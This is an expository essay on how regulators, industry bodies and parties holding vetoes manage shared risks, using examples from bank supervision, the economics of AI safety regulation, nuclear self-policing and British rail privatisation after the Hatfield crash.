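Even a regulator that cares only about the public can be too lenient if its main power is all-or-nothing. Henderson and Spindler (2016), in *Taking Systemic Risk Seriously in Financial Regulation*, examine the power of American bank examiners to shut down a bank, which they call the regulatory veto. They compare it to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept the offer or leave both with nothing. The second player is better off accepting even a small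 amount.

Suppose a bank's ordinary business is worth 50 to society, and the bank can earn extra profit by taking risks that do expected harm to others. If the regulator can only close the bank or leave it alone, it does better to tolerate any expected harm below 50. The bank can therefore choose risks with an expected harm of 49. The regulator could threaten to close the bank if expected harm reaches 10, but the bank knows that society would lose more from the closure than it gained.

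Henderson and Spindler want to make such threats more credible. Milder powers also help. Examiners already have some, such as requiring more capital or stopping a single activity. If they can close a trading desk that is worth only 5 to society, the desk can't do harm of 49 without risking closure.

More supervision is not enough if the regulator is unwilling to act. Federal examiners spent over 160,000 hours supervising Washington Mutual in the years before the bank failed in 2008.

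### A minimum standard that lowers safety

A guardian can set a minimum standard before the parties make their choices. But the parties will adapt to the standard, and a weak one can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine.

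The developer brings the product to a safety level $\beta_0$, and the specialist then raises it to $\beta_1$. In a simple version, safety is the only quality that matters, revenue equals $\beta_1$, and the two firms divide it equally. Costs rise with the square of the safety each firm adds, so their profits are

$$U_{\text{developer}}=\tfrac12\beta_1-\beta_0^2,\qquad U_{\text{specialist}}=\tfrac12\beta_1-(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2.$$

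Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 and the final level is 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. The rule can lower the final level even though the product already exceeds 0.4, because the developer can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement. The developer loses some revenue but saves more on safety work.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
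|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the rule, a specialist that received a completely unsafe product would raise its safety only to 0.25, so the developer would have a reason to contribute. The rule removes that reason by guaranteeing the specialist's effort. This resembles Varian's total-effort game, where a party that moves first can do little and leave the work to the next.

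In this example, a minimum below 0.375 for the specialist alone changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't lower it, since the specialist has to comply. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this shape, if both firms share the revenue and the minimum applies only to the specialist, there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that lowers final safety. The harmful range is narrower when the developer's share is smaller. If the developer gets a fifth of the revenue, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 lower safety.

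The backfire also occurs in some versions where the firms choose both safety and performance. In one example with three specialists, a safety minimum that applied only to the specialists made two of the three final products less safe.

In the table's third row, requiring the developer to keep doing what it did before is enough to prevent the damage. In the last row, stricter minimums for both firms double the level of safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms couldn't reach this result by a simple promise, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the developer had done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation.

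In the game, a poorly placed standard can backfire, but this is not evidence that any existing law has done so. The game assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that the developer knows the specialist will comply. A guardian worried about blame might still be tempted by a weak standard, since most firms already meet it and few will complain.

### Choosing a guardian

A guardian needs information about the risk, enough independence to act on it, and enough power to make the parties change. Guardians tend to differ in which of these they lack.

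| Guardian | Information | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public regulator** | Often relies on what parties disclose | Can resist the parties, but faces political pressure | Can use the law |
| **Industry body** | Knows the work from inside | Depends on its members | Mostly peer pressure |
| **Several parties with vetoes** | Each knows its own part best | Each protects its own interests | Can block, but can't make others act |

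An insurer that covers every party is another possible guardian, with its own reasons for wanting fewer accidents.

A public regulator may see only part of the system. The IMF's surcharge simulation had four banks in one country and two in another. Calculated from the whole network, the surcharges for the two banks in the second country were 1.56% and 1.06% of their risk-weighted assets. A national regulator that saw only the links within that country would have set them at 0.58% and 0.34%. Three of the four banks in the first country would have faced higher surcharges under the narrower view, so missing information can make a regulator too strict as well as too lenient.

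Regulators may also be too close to the firms they know best. Henderson and Spindler warn that lobbying and staff moves between banks and regulators tend to favour established banks. A separate budget and limits on these moves might help, but a regulator that avoided the industry altogether would learn less about it.

### An industry that polices itself

In the March 1979 accident at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. Much the same sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, without serious damage, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In December 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

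The companies were hostages because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Suppose there are 50 companies, and an accident costs the company responsible 1,000 and each of the others 40. A precaution that costs 20 a year and lowers the annual chance of an accident by one percentage point saves its owner an average of only 10 a year, so the owner won't buy it voluntarily. But it also saves the other 49 companies a total of 19.6 a year, so they have good reason to press the owner to buy it, or even to help pay for it.

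INPO had better access to some information than the government did. Its inspection teams included staff from other plants, and its reports were confidential, so companies could speak more freely. It also used embarrassment, showing chief executives how their plants compared with their peers'.

This wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make the necessary changes. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's leadership, and the company's top executives left. Rees argued that INPO's authority depended partly on the NRC's power in the background.

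It also mattered that there were only a few dozen companies, that they used similar technology, and that most had regional monopolies. They had little to lose by helping one another. In a competitive industry, customers might leave a company for its rivals after an accident. If each of the other 49 companies gained 40 from the accident instead of losing 40, they would have no financial reason to prevent it.

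Self-policing also protects outsiders only to the extent that harming them hurts the industry. If the public can't tell which industry caused a disease, other companies have less reason to stop the one responsible. Confidential reports make it harder for outsiders to check whether self-policing works. American nuclear plants became more reliable after INPO's creation, but the NRC tightened its own oversight at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Both organisations were overseeing Davis-Besse while the acid was damaging its reactor.

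### When every party can say no

Parties can also restrain one another by sharing control. In the 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue that this could reduce risk-taking with powerful AI. A party in sole control may accept a danger to everyone for a benefit only it values, but if several parties have to agree, each must think the risk is worth taking.

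Suppose a project has a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each of three parties 1,000, so each party's expected loss is 10. The table shows the benefits of two possible projects.

| | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Benefit to C | Total benefit less expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project 1** | 25 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| **Project 2** | 25 | 12 | 4 | +11 |

If A decided alone, it would go ahead with either project. If every party has a veto, neither project goes ahead. Stopping project 1 is right, because it would make the group worse off. But C also blocks project 2, because C would lose 6, and the group misses a gain of 11. A could offer C 7 to agree and still come out ahead, but C might hold out for more. The parties could also all agree to a project that harms somebody without a veto.

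Adding vetoes also lets fewer dangerous proposals through but blocks more safe ones. Suppose three reviewers each hold a veto, and each independently refuses 10% of safe proposals and approves 20% of dangerous ones. Together they approve only 0.8% of dangerous proposals but refuse 27% of safe ones. Reviewers may also become less careful if they rely on each other to catch mistakes, as in Cheng's model of redundant checkers.

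The effect depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Suppose three agencies each recognise a failing bank 80% of the time, independently. If all three have to agree before closing it, they do so only 51% of the time. If any one can close it, at least one does so 99% of the time, although they will also close more sound banks. Letting each party veto a dangerous activity before it starts therefore protects the system, but if each can also veto stopping it, the activity can continue.

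### Britain's railways after the split

From 1994, the British government split British Rail, the public company that ran both track and trains, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) lists reasons such a change might make railways less safe. Responsibilities might become unclear, important information might not pass between companies, and private firms might spend less on safety to increase profits.

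Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, tested this fear using accident data from 1967 to 2003. Accidents per train-kilometre had been falling under British Rail, so Evans extended those trends to estimate how many accidents would have happened without privatisation. Evans's OECD report gives the results for roughly the first ten years after privatisation.

| Type of accident | Expected | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
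|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Significant train accidents, fatal or not | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

The figures for individuals exclude trespassers. A difference of more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, so the improvements in the first and last rows are probably real. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, doesn't claim that privatisation caused the improvements, but regards the results as strong evidence that it didn't make the railway less safe.

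The evidence is weaker for rare disasters. Given the standard error in the second row, the true difference could plausibly range from about 12 fewer fatal train accidents to 8 more. These accidents also killed more people than expected, 59 instead of about 40, mostly because the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31. Evans sees no reason to blame privatisation for the severity of that crash. Still, a guardian trying to prevent catastrophes would want stronger evidence than nine accidents provide.

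One of the nine was the derailment at Hatfield, north of London, in October 2000, which killed four people and injured more than 70. A rail broke because repeated pressure from train wheels had cracked it in many places. Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, had hired the contractor Balfour Beatty to maintain it. The official inquiry found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty.

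In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, Kemp argues that the inquiry should have paid more attention to how the government had divided the railway. The rail cracking depended on the trains' wheels, suspension and braking as well as the track, and different organisations made decisions about each. In Kemp's view, nobody was accountable for the safety of the railway as a whole. Railtrack had also passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to contractors. One of its regional quality managers told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety."

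British Rail might not have prevented the accident either. Kemp acknowledges that British Rail's specifications for new trains had never addressed this kind of cracking, and that it had never managed the interface between wheel and rail particularly well. He adds that aviation is very safe even though separate organisations run the aircraft, airports and air traffic control. Dividing a system among companies is less dangerous when someone has the knowledge and authority to resolve problems between them.

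The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that the Hatfield and Ladbroke Grove crashes would not have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible but notes that other accidents might have happened instead. An inquiry can trace how divided responsibility contributed to one crash, but it can't count the crashes that the new arrangements prevented. Hatfield can therefore be an example of the danger of dividing responsibility even if the railway as a whole was no less safe than before.

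Evans's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of division, because Britain increased the staff of its railway safety regulator as a result of privatisation. Britain also kept changing its railway safety bodies, and by 2008 none of those created in 1994 still existed in the same form. Japan's railways also had fewer accidents than expected after privatisation, 331 instead of 452, though this could be chance. But Japan divided its passenger railways mainly by region and left most track and trains under the same company, so its experience provides little evidence about the effect of separating them.

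Blame affected how the railway responded to Hatfield. According to Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack?*, Railtrack found so many cracks elsewhere that it imposed speed restrictions and replaced rails urgently, which caused many delays and cancellations. Any passengers who drove instead faced more danger on the road, but an accident there would not have counted against Railtrack. The investigators shared their technical findings with the industry early. But the Health and Safety Executive's 2002 *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* says they couldn't produce a final report until the position on possible legal proceedings was clear, and that report appeared in 2006.

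The publicly owned Network Rail took over the track from Railtrack and spent much more on renewing it. *Remembering Hatfield*, published by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, reports that the number of broken rails fell from a long-term average of 750 a year to about 150. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, counted no fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns in the twelve calendar years from 2008 to 2019. In August 2020, a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland after heavy rain washed stones onto the track, and three people died. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a contractor had not built a drain beside the line according to its design, and that Network Rail had not noticed.
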